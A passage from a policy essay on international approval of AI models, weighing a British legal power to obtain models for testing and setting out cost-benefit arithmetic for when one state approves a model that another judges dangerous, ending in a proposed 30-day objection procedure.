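The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee regards the lack of a legal power to obtain models as one of the main gaps in British policy. Parliament could make early access to models a condition of selling them in Britain. Developers might then launch there later than elsewhere, and an American export order could still forbid them to comply. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute plans to publish proposed international standards for the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That would help countries that can't afford a testing body, provided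 developers keep giving the institute access.

### A model that one state approves and another refuses

Suppose the developer's home state, A, approves the hosted service and state B rejects it, but people in both can reach it online. If B objects only to the model's medical advice, blocking the service will protect most of the people B is worried about.

Now suppose B objects because its testers estimate a 50% chance that the model will cause $60 billion of harm worldwide through cyberattacks. The expected harm is $30 billion and the service is worth $18 billion, so B thinks nobody should approve the model. B would receive a tenth of both the benefit and the harm. Nine-tenths of the attacks on B would come from users in other countries or from people who get around the block.

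By refusing, B gives up $1.8 billion and reduces its own expected harm from $3 billion to $2.7 billion. The refusal costs six times what it saves. A government that considered only its own people would therefore admit a model that it believed the whole world should refuse. (Aviation authorities rarely face this problem, because an aircraft that stays out of a country's airspace can't crash there.)

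None of the three arrangements solves this alone. Separate decisions leave B with the choice just described. Mutual recognition would oblige B to admit the service unless the agreement had an emergency exception, and using the exception would help B as little as refusing the service would under separate decisions. If the states share results, A at least learns what B's testers found. But even if A believes the findings, it still benefits on balance if it receives half of the benefit and suffers a twentieth of the harm, as in the earlier example, because it gains $9 billion and expects to lose $1.5 billion.

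Certification gives B more influence, because A could lose much more money by losing its certificate than one model earns. But the threat may be too large to be credible. Other states would have to give up trade with A over a single disputed approval, even though A's regulator might meet the international standard in every other respect.

A narrower rule would suit this case better. Any participating state could object to an approval by presenting test results that indicate a danger to other countries. The launch would then wait up to 30 days while testers from a third state repeated the disputed test and the international body that had reviewed the training run ruled on the objection. If the body missed the deadline, the approval would stand. States would keep settling disputes about medical advice, privacy or political content for themselves.

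The wait would cost about $1 billion in lost sales. Blocking a model that would have done $60 billion of harm saves $42 billion after subtracting the value of the service, so the wait is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2.4% chance of leading to such a block. The 30-day limit matters too, because similar procedures can take much longer. Under the European procedure for genetically modified crops, which also lets other countries object, one maize application was still undecided after twelve years.

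Persuading the United States to accept the rule would be hard, because the rule would let a foreign government delay an American launch. In September 2026 the White House did not even want British testers to see American models before its own officials had.
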